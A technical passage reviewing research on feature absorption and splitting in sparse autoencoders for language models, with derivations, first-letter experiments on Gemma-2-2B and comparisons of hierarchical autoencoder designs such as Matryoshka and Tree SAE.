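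To detect such splits, they trained linear probes on a few latents at a time and counted a concept as split if an extra latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. For the letter L, a second latent raised the score by about 0.08, and each latent after that added less than 0.01. For N, a second latent made almost no difference.

Splitting the latent for L in two reveals real subconcepts. Each new latent has a simple description, and together they cover everything the original did. Whether one latent or two is better depends on what a researcher wants to know.

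Other splits leave only fragments of the original latent, with no latent of the right size for the whole. Zhang and colleagues took the tokens that a letter's latent covers in a dictionary of about 4,000 latents and looked for the same tokens in a dictionary of 65,000. With 40 latents active per token in both, they typically found 579 fragments, which are latents with at least half of their tokens among the original latent's tokens. Together the fragments covered only 75% of the original latent's tokens. The smallest single latent that contained nearly all of the fragments' tokens was active on 11 times as many tokens as the fragments were.

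A practical test is whether a few latents can recover the concept on held-out examples. If they can, the latents are a convenient description of the concept, but the model itself may divide it differently.

### The missing "short"

In a sparse autoencoder for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, latent 6510 looks like a detector for tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it is inactive on "short". The model's activation still encodes the first letter, since a linear probe can correctly predict the letter from it and the model can spell the word.

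On the word "short", latent 1085 is active instead of latent 6510, the main latent for words that start with S. Latent 1085 responds to variants of "short", such as "SHORT". The cosine between its decoder vector and the probe's "starts with S" direction is 0.12, about a fifth of the cosine for latent 6510. But latent 1085 activates about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other words, so it adds a similar amount along that direction.

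Chanin and colleagues then asked the model for the word's first letter and set one latent at a time to zero. Zeroing latent 1085 lowered the score of "S", relative to the other letters, far more than zeroing any other latent. The effect disappeared when they removed the "starts with S" direction from the latent's vector before zeroing it. So latent 1085, the latent for the word "short", was also supplying the first letter while the general latent stayed off, a pattern the researchers named absorption.

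### Why training rewards absorption

The cause is the pressure for sparsity. Suppose that a parent concept is present in 30% of inputs and its child in 10%, always together with the parent. If each has its own latent and both latents work as their labels suggest, an input with the child needs two active latents. If the child's latent also carries the parent's direction, one is enough:

| Input | Share of inputs | Active latents, separate | Active latents, absorbed |
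|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and child | 10% | 2 | 1 |
| Parent only | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.4 | 0.3 |

To check that nothing is lost, let $f_p$ and $f_c$ be perpendicular vectors of length 1 for the parent and the child. An input with both is $h = f_p + f_c$. Chanin and colleagues consider a family of autoencoders with a parameter $\delta$ between 0 (no absorption) and 1 (full absorption):

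$$z_p = \mathrm{ReLU}\left((f_p - \delta f_c)^{\top}h\right), \quad z_c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(f_c^{\top}h\right), \quad d_p = f_p, \quad d_c = f_c + \delta f_p.$$

When both concepts are present, the parent's latent has the value $1-\delta$ and the child's has the value 1. The reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)f_p + (f_c + \delta f_p) = f_p + f_c,$$

which is exact for every $\delta$. When only the parent is present, its latent has the value 1 and the reconstruction is again exact. The average sum of the activations, which the training objective penalises, is

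$$0.1\,(2-\delta) + 0.2 = 0.4 - 0.1\,\delta.$$

The error is always zero and the penalty falls steadily as $\delta$ grows, so full absorption minimises the objective. For other frequencies, the slope of the penalty with respect to $\delta$ is minus the probability of the child. Many autoencoders also require decoder vectors to have length 1. The child's latent then needs an activation of $\sqrt{2}$ to carry both directions, which raises the penalty under full absorption from 0.3 to 0.34, still less than the 0.4 without absorption.

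This proves that absorption lowers the loss within one family of solutions, but not that training will find an absorbed solution. To test whether it does, Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder with four latents on artificial data with four known concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one concept occurred only together with another, the autoencoder learned the absorbed solution, and the other two concepts were unaffected.

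Absorption can also be partial. When the parent's strength varied across inputs, the parent's latent still activated alongside the child's, but at 0.22 instead of 1, and it switched off when the parent was weaker than usual. Absorption also appeared in a variant of the Top-K design, which has no sparsity penalty. That design fixes the number of active latents, so absorbing the parent frees a place for another one.

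The absorbed decoder vector, $f_c + f_p$, has the form Park et al. derived for a child concept, with the parent as one component. The decoder can therefore preserve the hierarchy's geometry even though the parent's latent fails to activate on some inputs that contain the parent concept.

### Twenty-six detectors

First letters make a good test of absorption because every word has exactly one and the right answer is certain. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B prompts with a few solved examples, followed by a new word and the phrase "has the first letter:". They recorded the activation at the new word, then trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the words and tested it on the rest.

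They applied the test to all the autoencoders with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection. For each letter, they first found the main latent, or several if the letter was split between latents, such as one for upper case and one for lower case. They then looked for words on which the probe was right and all the main latents were inactive. They counted such a word as absorbed if one latent had a much larger effect on the model's answer than any other and pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly.

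Every autoencoder tested showed absorption, including those trained for the study on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. The measure undercounts absorption because it misses cases in which several latents share the absorption or the main latent is weakly active. It also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because in later layers attention has already copied the first letter to the position where the model answers.

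Zhang and colleagues measured absorption in another set of autoencoders for the same model. They replaced the intervention with a simpler criterion, that another latent must supply at least 40% of the activation's component along the probe's direction. In Top-K autoencoders with 65,000 latents, the absorption rate was 22 to 32% when 20 to 40 latents were active per token. It was at most 2.4% in every Top-K autoencoder with 160 or more active latents. The rate never exceeded 7.8% in ReLU autoencoders, but a low rate doesn't always mean that the main latents worked well. In the sparsest ReLU autoencoders, the main latents were active on as little as 9% of a letter's words, and often no other latent made up for the words they missed.

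In these results for Top-K autoencoders with 65,000 latents, allowing more active latents solves one problem but creates another. A "narrower latent" is one with at least half of its tokens in the letter.

| Active latents per token | Main latent active when a narrower one is | Main latent's tokens that start with the letter | Letters it covers at least half of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 41% | 80% | 0.3 |
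| 160 | 91% | 42% | 1.0 |
| 640 | 99% | 16% | 8.9 |

At 40 active latents, the main latent is usually right when it is active but misses many words. At 640, it misses almost no words but responds to about nine letters. Chanin and colleagues found the same trade-off in Gemma Scope, where no latent detected its letter as well as the linear probe did.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a latent to detect features of text such as deception or bias. Researchers interpret a latent by reading the passages that activate it most, which can't include the cases it misses. The misses are also systematic. Latent 6510 will fail on "short" every time, and a test set without that word will not expose the failure.

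Interventions have the same weakness, since setting latent 6510 to zero has no effect on a word for which it is already zero. When Chanin and colleagues tried to change the model's answer by switching off one letter's latent and switching on another's, the answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption would explain at least some of the failures.

### Does the dictionary contain the human tree?

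Absorption concerns one parent at a time. Zhang and colleagues used formal concept analysis to compare whole hierarchies. This method starts with a table of which latents are active on which tokens, then matches sets of latents with the tokens that activate all of them. Ordering these sets of tokens by inclusion produces a lattice, which is like a tree except that a set can have several parents.

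The analysis covered 36 ReLU and Top-K autoencoders, with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, on 168,964 tokens from Gemma-2-2B's vocabulary. Because real activations are noisy, one set of tokens counted as inside another if at least 70% of its tokens were. A concept's node was the smallest latent that was active on at least 70% of the concept's tokens. The classical method keeps only the tokens shared by all such latents, but this often removed most of the letter's own tokens.

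Only 5% of the letters' nodes matched their letter. The most common result, in 55% of cases, was a latent that covered almost all of the letter's tokens but was 2.7 times as large as that set. The node for B, for example, also included "getBean" and "listBox". Nodes generally favoured tokens with the letter in second place, so the latents had learned something close to "this letter is near the start".

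The researchers then checked 58,104 pairs of nested human concepts, such as words starting with "st" (the child) within words starting with "s" (the parent). The child's node was strictly inside the parent's in only 0.8% of the pairs. In 39%, both concepts had the same node, and in 29%, neither node contained the other. In most of the remaining pairs, the parent had no usable node.

The 0.8% sounds worse than it is, partly because about two thirds of the pairs consist of a three-letter beginning within a two-letter one, such as "str" within "st". An autoencoder has little reason to give "str" its own latent, and strict nesting is impossible without one. When the parent had a node, 78 to 98% of the children lay inside it, depending on the kind of concept. So the parent's latent usually covered the child, but there was no separate latent for the child inside it.

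For two-letter beginnings within a letter, neither node contained the other in 27% of pairs, compared with 1.4% when Zhang and colleagues replaced the beginning with random words starting with the same letter. For example, words starting with "tw" belong to both the "t near the start" latent and the "w near the start" latent. The second is smaller, so it becomes their node, and "tw" ends up under W. Results were similar for lists of words with related meanings. Weekdays and months had their own latents, but in 60% of such cases the list's node lay outside the node for its group, such as *time*, and only 12% were strictly nested.

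Starting from the latents instead of the human concepts gives a better result. For each latent, the researchers found its upper latent, the smallest other latent that contained it. A language model wrote a short rule for each of the two, and a separate test on new tokens checked whether the lower one was a kind of the upper one:

| Share of tokens on which the upper latent is active | Pairs tested | True is-a pairs |
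|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 40 | 70% |
| 1–10% | 37 | 32% |
| Over 10% | 37 | 3% |

For instance, latents for Reuters and CNN lay under one for news media. When the researchers swapped the upper latent for an unrelated one of the same size, no pair passed. The sample had only 40 pairs, so the true pass rate for the original pairs could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 82%. Of the latents that had an upper latent, 87% had one in the widest group, where inclusion almost never meant an is-a relation. The dictionary therefore contains parts of a meaningful hierarchy among many inclusions unrelated to meaning.

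Describing a latent is easier than finding a latent for a human concept, because a language model can make up a description for any set of tokens, whereas the concept has to match a latent that already exists.

Some concepts appear only when two latents are active together. For example, one latent responded to names from the ancient world and another to words meaning "outdated", and both were active on words such as "fossil" and "antiquity". Among 120 pairs of latents that were active together unusually often, a short rule described the shared tokens well for 31%. The separation theorems allow this kind of conjunction, but here nobody chose the concepts in advance.

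### Does the child absorb the parent?

In the original account, a general concept contains a specific one, and the latent for the specific concept activates in place of the latent for the general one. Zhang and colleagues argue that the two latents usually represent overlapping concepts, neither of which contains the other.

The main example is the letter S in a small Top-K autoencoder. The main latent for S missed 682 of the test words, and one other latent absorbed 306 of those. That latent was active on 4,379 tokens, but only 56% of them started with S. The rest had "st" elsewhere, as in "isStatic" and "RestController". The two concepts were therefore "s near the start" and "st anywhere". On words where they overlap, such as "stasis", the autoencoder used the more specific concept, "st anywhere".

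Across all the autoencoders, 99.99% of the 7,067 absorbing latents neither contained the main latent nor lay inside it. This is weak evidence for choosing between the accounts, because an absorbing latent is active where the main latent is not. The latent for "short" would also lie outside latent 6510, even though every "short" starts with S. About half of the absorbing latents' tokens did not start with the letter, which is better evidence. Many of these latents stood for a word and its translations, such as "love", "Liebe" and "amor".

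The original explanation can accommodate such overlaps. Suppose that the child sometimes occurs without the parent, with probability $p_{\text{alone}}$, and with the parent with probability $p_{\text{both}}$. Partial absorption then adds a false parent component whenever the child is alone, with a squared error of $\delta^2$. If the sparsity penalty has weight $\lambda$, the loss changes by

$$-\lambda\,p_{\text{both}}\,\delta + p_{\text{alone}}\,\delta^2,$$

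which is lowest at $\delta = \lambda\,p_{\text{both}}/(2\,p_{\text{alone}})$, or at 1 if that is smaller. Some absorption always pays, but much less when the overlap is small. If the parent accompanies the child 95% of the time, the best $\delta$ is $9.5\lambda$. At 56%, as in the "st" example, it is $0.64\lambda$. Chanin and colleagues observed partial absorption at 95% in their artificial data.

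The formula applies to autoencoders with a sparsity penalty. In the Top-K design, dropping the parent's latent frees a place for another latent, which may justify a larger error. Zhang and colleagues found that the main latent usually still had a positive score on the words it missed. With 20 places, its score was positive on 85 to 96% of those words, but other latents scored higher. With 80 or more places, its typical rank was between 500 and 2,900, far below the cut-off.

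Chanin and colleagues explain why an autoencoder uses one fewer latent when two concepts occur together, and Zhang and colleagues show that those concepts are often not a parent and its child. A repair method that looks for children inside a parent would therefore miss the "st" latent. Absorption also rarely comes from a single latent. In the Top-K autoencoder with 65,000 latents and 40 active per token, a letter had about 79 absorbing latents, 26 of which accounted for half of the absorbed words.

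### Tool, labels or model?

The autoencoder itself can cause absorption. Absorption occurred in artificial data whose concepts the researchers had defined themselves, so neither a poor label nor a model that represented the concepts poorly could explain it. In Gemma-2-2B, absorption also changed with the width and sparsity of the dictionary while the model and the labels stayed the same.

Other mismatches come from the labels. If a latent stands for "b near the start", its response to "getBean" is an error only if we label the latent "starts with B". Descriptions of latents can hide such differences. One rule for the B latent scored 0.93 on a held-out sample but had an F1 score of 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. Still, the human label isn't arbitrary, because the model is prompted for the first letter and a linear probe identifies that letter with 96% accuracy.

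Some of the misses come from the model itself. The latents for B and M often missed Indonesian verbs that start with "ber-" or "me-". Of the verbs that the probe classified correctly, other latents absorbed only 1 of 84 with "ber-" and 6 of 243 with "me-". Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the first letter of these words weakly. Overall, absorption accounted for only 19% of the tokens that the letters' nodes missed, so a missed example is not by itself evidence of absorption.

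A more radical view is that researchers misjudged the network's own neurons and may not need an autoencoder at all. Anthropic had justified its autoencoders by pointing to polysemantic neurons, such as the image network's cat-and-car neuron. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that this neuron detects a shape that cats and cars share, and that other neurons begin with one core pattern and add related ones, a process Cammarata calls recursive generalization. Cammarata attributes much of the confusion in the old network's last layers to its architecture, and reports that 99 to 100% of last-layer neurons are easy to interpret in a network with later improvements but the same size and training data.

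Earlier work on the same image network suggests the opposite. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders split some of the network's mixed neurons into cleaner parts and found curve detectors that were not apparent from the neurons. Such a split doesn't refute Cammarata, however, because an autoencoder could also divide a single coherent pattern into narrower ones.

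For language models, the evidence depends on what researchers count as a neuron's meaning. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, describe neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to describe. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking tool, and in both cases it promotes the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

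Even if neurons are easy to describe, there could still be too many to follow. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 38% in the smallest model to 22% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Even if most neurons have one main function, a neuron for *animal* might not be active on every animal, just as absorption can keep a latent for *animal* from being active on every animal.

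It is also hard to tell whether one autoencoder is better than another. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench, the standard collection of tests and the source of Zhang and colleagues' 36 autoencoders, and concluded that two of its quality measures should not be used. Both measures involve deleting latents and checking which probes this affects. At some settings, both scores fell as the autoencoder trained longer. On artificial data with known concepts, most of them arranged in trees, one of the two measures ranked a perfect autoencoder below 11 of 35 trained ones.

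The other measures were noisier than researchers had assumed. When Chanin compared four variants of one design, only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished them, and 4 of those 7 measured reconstruction. A researcher who reduces absorption may therefore be unable to tell from these scores what the change made worse.

The audit did not cover the absorption measure, because that measure tests for a specific failure rather than general quality. Zhang and colleagues partly checked the measure without using the probe's direction, by counting the words on which a narrower latent was active and the main latents were not. Across Top-K autoencoders, this count correlated at 0.975 with the probe-based rate. This suggests that the measured rates don't depend on the probe's thresholds, but both measures still define the parent by its human label.

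## Can a sparse autoencoder be built to keep the hierarchy?

Absorption happens because the training loss falls when a general latent stays inactive on inputs that a specific latent covers, so longer training won't prevent it. Researchers have instead changed the loss, how the encoder selects latents, or how the dictionary is organised. Several of these designs keep general latents active on more of the inputs they should cover, but recovering the correct links between general and specific latents has been harder.

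### Nested dictionaries

In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) put the latents in a fixed order and train the earlier ones to reconstruct the activation without the later ones. The loss for their Gemma-2-2B autoencoder adds up the reconstruction errors of five nested dictionaries, made up of the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 latents and the full set of 65,536. The smallest dictionary has little room for narrow concepts, so its latents have to be broad.

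The earlier example of a parent and child with perpendicular unit vectors $f_p$ and $f_c$ shows how this discourages absorption. At absorption level $\delta$, the parent's latent has the value $1-\delta$ on an input with both concepts. If the small dictionary contains only that latent, its squared error is

$$\|f_p + f_c - (1-\delta)f_p\|^2 = 1 + \delta^2.$$

The missing child adds 1 to the loss with or without absorption, and absorption adds another $\delta^2$. In a standard autoencoder, the best $\delta$ was 1. If the small and full dictionaries each have a sparsity penalty with a weight $\lambda$ below 1, the best $\delta$ for their combined loss is $\lambda$, so absorption shrinks but doesn't disappear.

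The small dictionary can also mix the two concepts in a single direction, an error researchers call feature hedging. Suppose that 20% of inputs contain only the parent and 10% contain both concepts. The best single direction for reconstructing these inputs is tilted 22.5 degrees from $f_p$ towards $f_c$. Its average squared error is 0.059, compared with 0.1 for $f_p$. The larger dictionary counteracts the tilt but may not remove all of it.

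Bussmann and colleagues first tested the design on artificial data, using a tree of 20 concepts in which a child could occur only with its parent. In a standard autoencoder, a parent's latent was inactive whenever a child's latent was active, but in the Matryoshka autoencoder it stayed active. They found the same difference in a small model trained on children's stories. When a standard autoencoder grew from 300 to 1,000 latents, its latent for female words stopped activating on "Lily". A Matryoshka autoencoder with 25,000 latents had a latent for "Lily" and also one for female names that still activated on "Lily".

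In Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 40 active latents per token, the Matryoshka autoencoder had an absorption rate of 0.05 for first letters, compared with 0.49 for a similar autoencoder without nesting. It needed about one latent per letter instead of three. It explained 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. It also did best on two tests that delete latents and check how this affects classifiers, but Chanin's audit advised against using these two SAEBench measures.

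Nesting orders latents from broad to narrow but doesn't record which narrow latents belong under which broad ones. A researcher has to infer afterwards that the latent for "Lily" belongs under the latent for female names.

### One latent at a time

A standard encoder scores every latent against the original activation. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) replaced it with matching pursuit, an older algorithm that selects latents one at a time. At each step, the algorithm selects the latent whose vector has the largest inner product with the unexplained part of the activation, then subtracts that latent's contribution. The remainder is always perpendicular to the latent just selected, which suits a hierarchy in which the step from parent to child is perpendicular to the parent.

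For example, suppose the dictionary contains *animal* at (1, 0, 0) and two similar steps from *animal* to its children, (0, 1, 0) for *dog* and (0, 0.8, 0.6) for *wolf*. The activation for a dog is (2, 1, 0).

| | Unexplained part | Score of *animal* | Score of *dog* step | Score of *wolf* step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step | (2, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Second step | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
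| Afterwards | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Matching pursuit selects *animal* first and the *dog* step second, and the reconstruction is exact. A standard encoder would give the *wolf* step a score of 0.8 and need a threshold to exclude it. With matching pursuit, that score drops to 0 once the *dog* step accounts for the rest of the activation.

However, the algorithm doesn't prevent the autoencoder from learning an absorbed latent. If the dictionary also contained the whole dog vector, scaled to length 1, that latent would score 2.24 in the first step, so the algorithm would select it instead of *animal*. It would explain the entire activation, leaving *animal* inactive.

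Experiments with matching pursuit have given mixed results. On artificial data with 11 top-level concepts and 9 children, Costa and colleagues found that it recovered both the hierarchy and the similarities among siblings, except when the siblings were very similar. A Matryoshka autoencoder preserved the hierarchy but gave siblings vectors that pointed partly away from each other. In four image models, matching pursuit also reconstructed activations better than the other designs at the same sparsity. However, when Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) compared several designs on GPT-2 small in *Tree SAE*, matching pursuit reconstructed activations best but did worse than a Top-K autoencoder on both absorption and splitting.

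### Tying each child to a parent

Park et al. described a child's vector as its parent's vector plus a vector perpendicular to it. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) built this decomposition into the dictionary. They gave each latent of a Top-K autoencoder its own small autoencoder, with 16 or 64 sublatents in a subspace of four or eight dimensions. Each small autoencoder runs only if its parent latent is among the 32 active ones, and it keeps only its strongest sublatent. The reconstruction adds the chosen sublatents' vectors to those of their parents.

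A sublatent can therefore never be active without its parent. This doesn't rule out absorption, because another top-level latent could specialise in dogs and leave the one for *animal* inactive. The loss also includes the top level's own reconstruction error, with a weight of 0.1, to make that level useful by itself.

In Gemma-2-2B, this design reconstructed activations better than a standard autoencoder and showed less absorption. Its latents also depended somewhat less on language. Muchane and colleagues translated 1,000 English passages into French and compared the eight strongest latents at the last token of each version. On average, 8.4 of a possible 16 latents appeared in only one of the two sets, compared with 9.8 for the standard autoencoder. To check the hierarchy, they read passages that activated the latents. One latent for marriage had sublatents for divorce and engagement, which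 are related to marriage but are not kinds of marriage.

Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, train four autoencoders together, with 2,048 to 16,384 latents. Every 5,000 training steps, each latent in a larger dictionary gets the most similar latent in the next smaller dictionary as its parent, except for the 20% with the weakest matches, which get none. If $z_i d_i$ is what latent $i$ adds to the reconstruction, the loss includes the penalty

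$$\Big\|z_p d_p - \sum_{c} z_c d_c\Big\|^2$$

for each parent $p$ and its children $c$. Training also replaces about 5% of the parents at random with their children when it computes the reconstruction.

If only one child is active, this penalty is zero only when the child points in exactly the same direction as its parent, which would remove everything specific to the child. Luo and colleagues give the penalty a weight of only 0.01, so the child can still keep its own meaning. The design thus encourages children to replace their parent, whereas Muchane and colleagues' sublatents add detail to the parent.

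Luo and colleagues measured how often a parent was active when its child was, and how well a parent's activity matched the rule "active if any child is active". They also showed a language model examples for both latents and asked whether the concepts formed a hierarchy. On all these measures, their links did better than links inferred between four separately trained autoencoders. The mismatch with the rule was 21.3 for the full design, 22.2 without the random replacements and 29.7 without the penalty. The penalty therefore reduced the mismatch more than the random replacements did, though a child could still be active without its parent.

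The Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues puts parents and children in a single dictionary. It sets a child's latent to zero whenever its parent's latent is zero. Like a Matryoshka autoencoder, it also requires the upper levels to reconstruct the activation without the lower ones. If a child stops activating during training, the Tree SAE reassigns it to a parent with a large accumulated error.

Cao and colleagues also show why joint activation is weak evidence for a link. One of their latents responded to expressions of time such as weekdays and "today". It was also weakly active on words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", so a latent for political words appeared to be its child. Another latent had no clear meaning but was active on 20% of tokens, so most narrow latents could be mistaken for its children.

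They therefore train a probe to predict when the child's latent is active and require, as a second condition, that both the parent's and the child's decoder vectors point partly in the probe's direction. If *animal* is (1, 0) and the step to *dog* is (0, 1), an ideal probe for dogs points along (0.71, 0.71), and its cosine with each vector is 0.71. An unrelated parent's vector would have a cosine near 0 with the probe.

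In Cao and colleagues' benchmark, a link passes if both latents are among the five closest to the probe's direction. Tree SAE had more passing links than the Top-K, Matryoshka and matching-pursuit autoencoders, and about as little absorption as the Matryoshka design. The benchmark gives Tree SAE an advantage, because they designed its loss to meet this condition. Even so, some of its links failed, and it had more latents that never activated than the other designs.

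### Supplying the tree in advance

Another approach is to start from a hierarchy that people have already written down. Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, do this for images. They take a tree such as WordNet's and use CLIP, the image-and-text model, to estimate a vector for each category. Their dictionary contains the difference between each category and its parent. An image of a cat should then be approximately

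$$\text{animal} + (\text{mammal} - \text{animal}) + (\text{cat} - \text{mammal}).$$

If the dictionary contained whole categories, the sparsest description of the image would be *cat* alone, the same shortcut that causes absorption. Using differences instead removes this shortcut. The algorithm also searches for concepts that form a single path from the root, so it should not describe a cat as both a mammal and a vehicle.

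Nguyen and colleagues prove that such paths are recoverable if the vectors meet certain conditions. For example, all the descendants of a category should lie in a cone around its vector, and the cones of siblings should not overlap. If parents are also perpendicular to the steps to their children and siblings form regular simplices, a tree with $L$ levels and $b$ children per category needs at least $L + b - 1$ dimensions. By their count, WordNet has a depth of 14 and at most 25 children per category, so the minimum is 38 dimensions, far below CLIP's 768.

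On real images, the method identified concepts more accurately than earlier sparse methods and classified images about as well. With few training examples, it was the most accurate classifier among the interpretable methods. It cannot be used to discover how CLIP organises concepts, though, because the researchers choose the tree before running the algorithm on any images.

### Testing the designs side by side

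Several of these papers use the first-letter test for absorption, but their scores are not directly comparable because the models, layers and dictionary sizes differ. Even the standard autoencoders used as baselines score very differently. Bussmann and colleagues' baseline had an absorption rate of 0.49, while Luo and colleagues' largest baseline scored 0.844 on a scale where 1 is best. Luo and colleagues' own design scored 0.922 with the same number of latents.

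Artificial data allow a fairer comparison. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) created activations from 16,384 known concepts in 768 dimensions. Of these, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, in which a child can occur only with its parent and siblings never occur together. Other concepts are correlated without being nested. The researchers then trained five types of autoencoder with 4,096 latents each and compared the latents with the true concepts.

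Matryoshka autoencoders had the best latents despite their poor reconstruction. Matching pursuit reconstructed the activations well without learning the true concepts. With far more concepts than dimensions, the concepts' vectors overlap by accident, and matching pursuit used these overlaps to reduce its error. This agrees with Cao and colleagues' results on GPT-2, so better reconstruction is poor evidence that a design has found the hierarchy. None of the five autoencoder types had an explicit tree, so the benchmark didn't test whether links between latents would help.

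*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) tested six designs on images, each with about 6,140 latents, 64 of them active at a time. One was a variant of the Matryoshka design that nests the number of active latents instead of the dictionary size. It has to reconstruct an activation from its 64 strongest latents, from its 128 strongest, and so on.

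For designs without an explicit tree, the researchers linked two latents if the parent was active in at least 90% of the cases in which the child was, giving more weight to cases where the child was strongly active. They then removed very small groups and latents with too many children. The table shows the resulting hierarchies for five of the designs, trained on CLIP activations:

| Design | Latents in the hierarchy | Links | Latents on the third level or below |
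|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 2,120 | 3,011 | 80 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 1,683 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 6,170 | 1,147 |
| Small autoencoder under each parent | 6,137 | 5,776 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The plain Top-K autoencoder had many latents that fit into a hierarchy. Nesting the dictionaries produced a smaller hierarchy, and only nested sparsity produced a substantial third level. Matching pursuit had no hierarchy by this measure, probably because selecting one latent makes similar latents less likely to be selected afterwards. A method based on joint activation cannot link a parent and child that are rarely active together.

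The design by Muchane and colleagues has a complete hierarchy by construction, but when Grandien and colleagues tested it on CLIP, its parents were almost never more general than their children. They measured a latent's generality by the variety of images that activated it. Their test used only 361 parents, while Muchane and colleagues' published language examples used at least 8,000, so the design may work better in its original setting.

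Grandien and colleagues also describe a "soft" form of absorption, in which the parent and child latents are both active but the parent gets weaker as the child gets stronger. The Matryoshka designs reduced ordinary absorption but still showed soft absorption. A researcher who checks only whether a latent is active would miss it.

### More than one parent

The hierarchies in the table also have too many links to be trees. In a tree, every latent except the root has exactly one parent, so there are fewer links than latents. The Top-K hierarchy has 3,011 links among 2,120 latents, or at least 1.4 parents per latent on average. With nested sparsity, the average is at least 1.8. Some of these links are probably accidental, since Grandien and colleagues inferred them from the kind of joint activation that misled researchers in Cao and colleagues' examples. But human categories often have multiple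 parents too. In WordNet, *dog* falls under both *canine* and *domestic animal*.

The designs by Muchane, Luo and Cao and their colleagues allow each child only one parent. If *dog* belongs to *canine*, the latent for *domestic animal* need not be active on dogs. The step from *canine* to *dog* would then probably absorb the direction for *domestic animal*. Muchane and colleagues' design could instead have two sublatents for *dog*, one under each parent, but this would split the concept.

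Grandien and colleagues therefore argue for graphs in which a concept can have several parents. The lattices that Zhang and colleagues built from latents also allow this, and they include a node for what two concepts have in common. But a dictionary of 65,536 latents has about 2.1 billion possible pairs, so a researcher would need a strict test to decide which pairs should get a node.

### The model's hierarchy or the designer's?

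A tree-shaped autoencoder will return a tree whether or not the model organises its concepts that way. Tests on artificial data generated from trees cannot settle whether the model does. As a useful control, researchers could train the same autoencoder on activations without any hierarchy and count how many of its links pass the same tests. They could also intervene on a parent concept's latent and check whether the model's predictions change for all of that concept's children.

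Hierarchies inferred after training are less constrained, but they can reflect associations that people would not call is-a relations. In the nested-sparsity autoencoder, Grandien and colleagues found that a sensible group of birds also contained angels, presumably because of their wings, and that eggs appeared under chickens. Another latent had swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables as its children. CLIP learned from images paired with text, and the word "pool" applies to both the water and the game. The autoencoder had placed two senses of one word under a common parent, as if they were kinds of the same thing.
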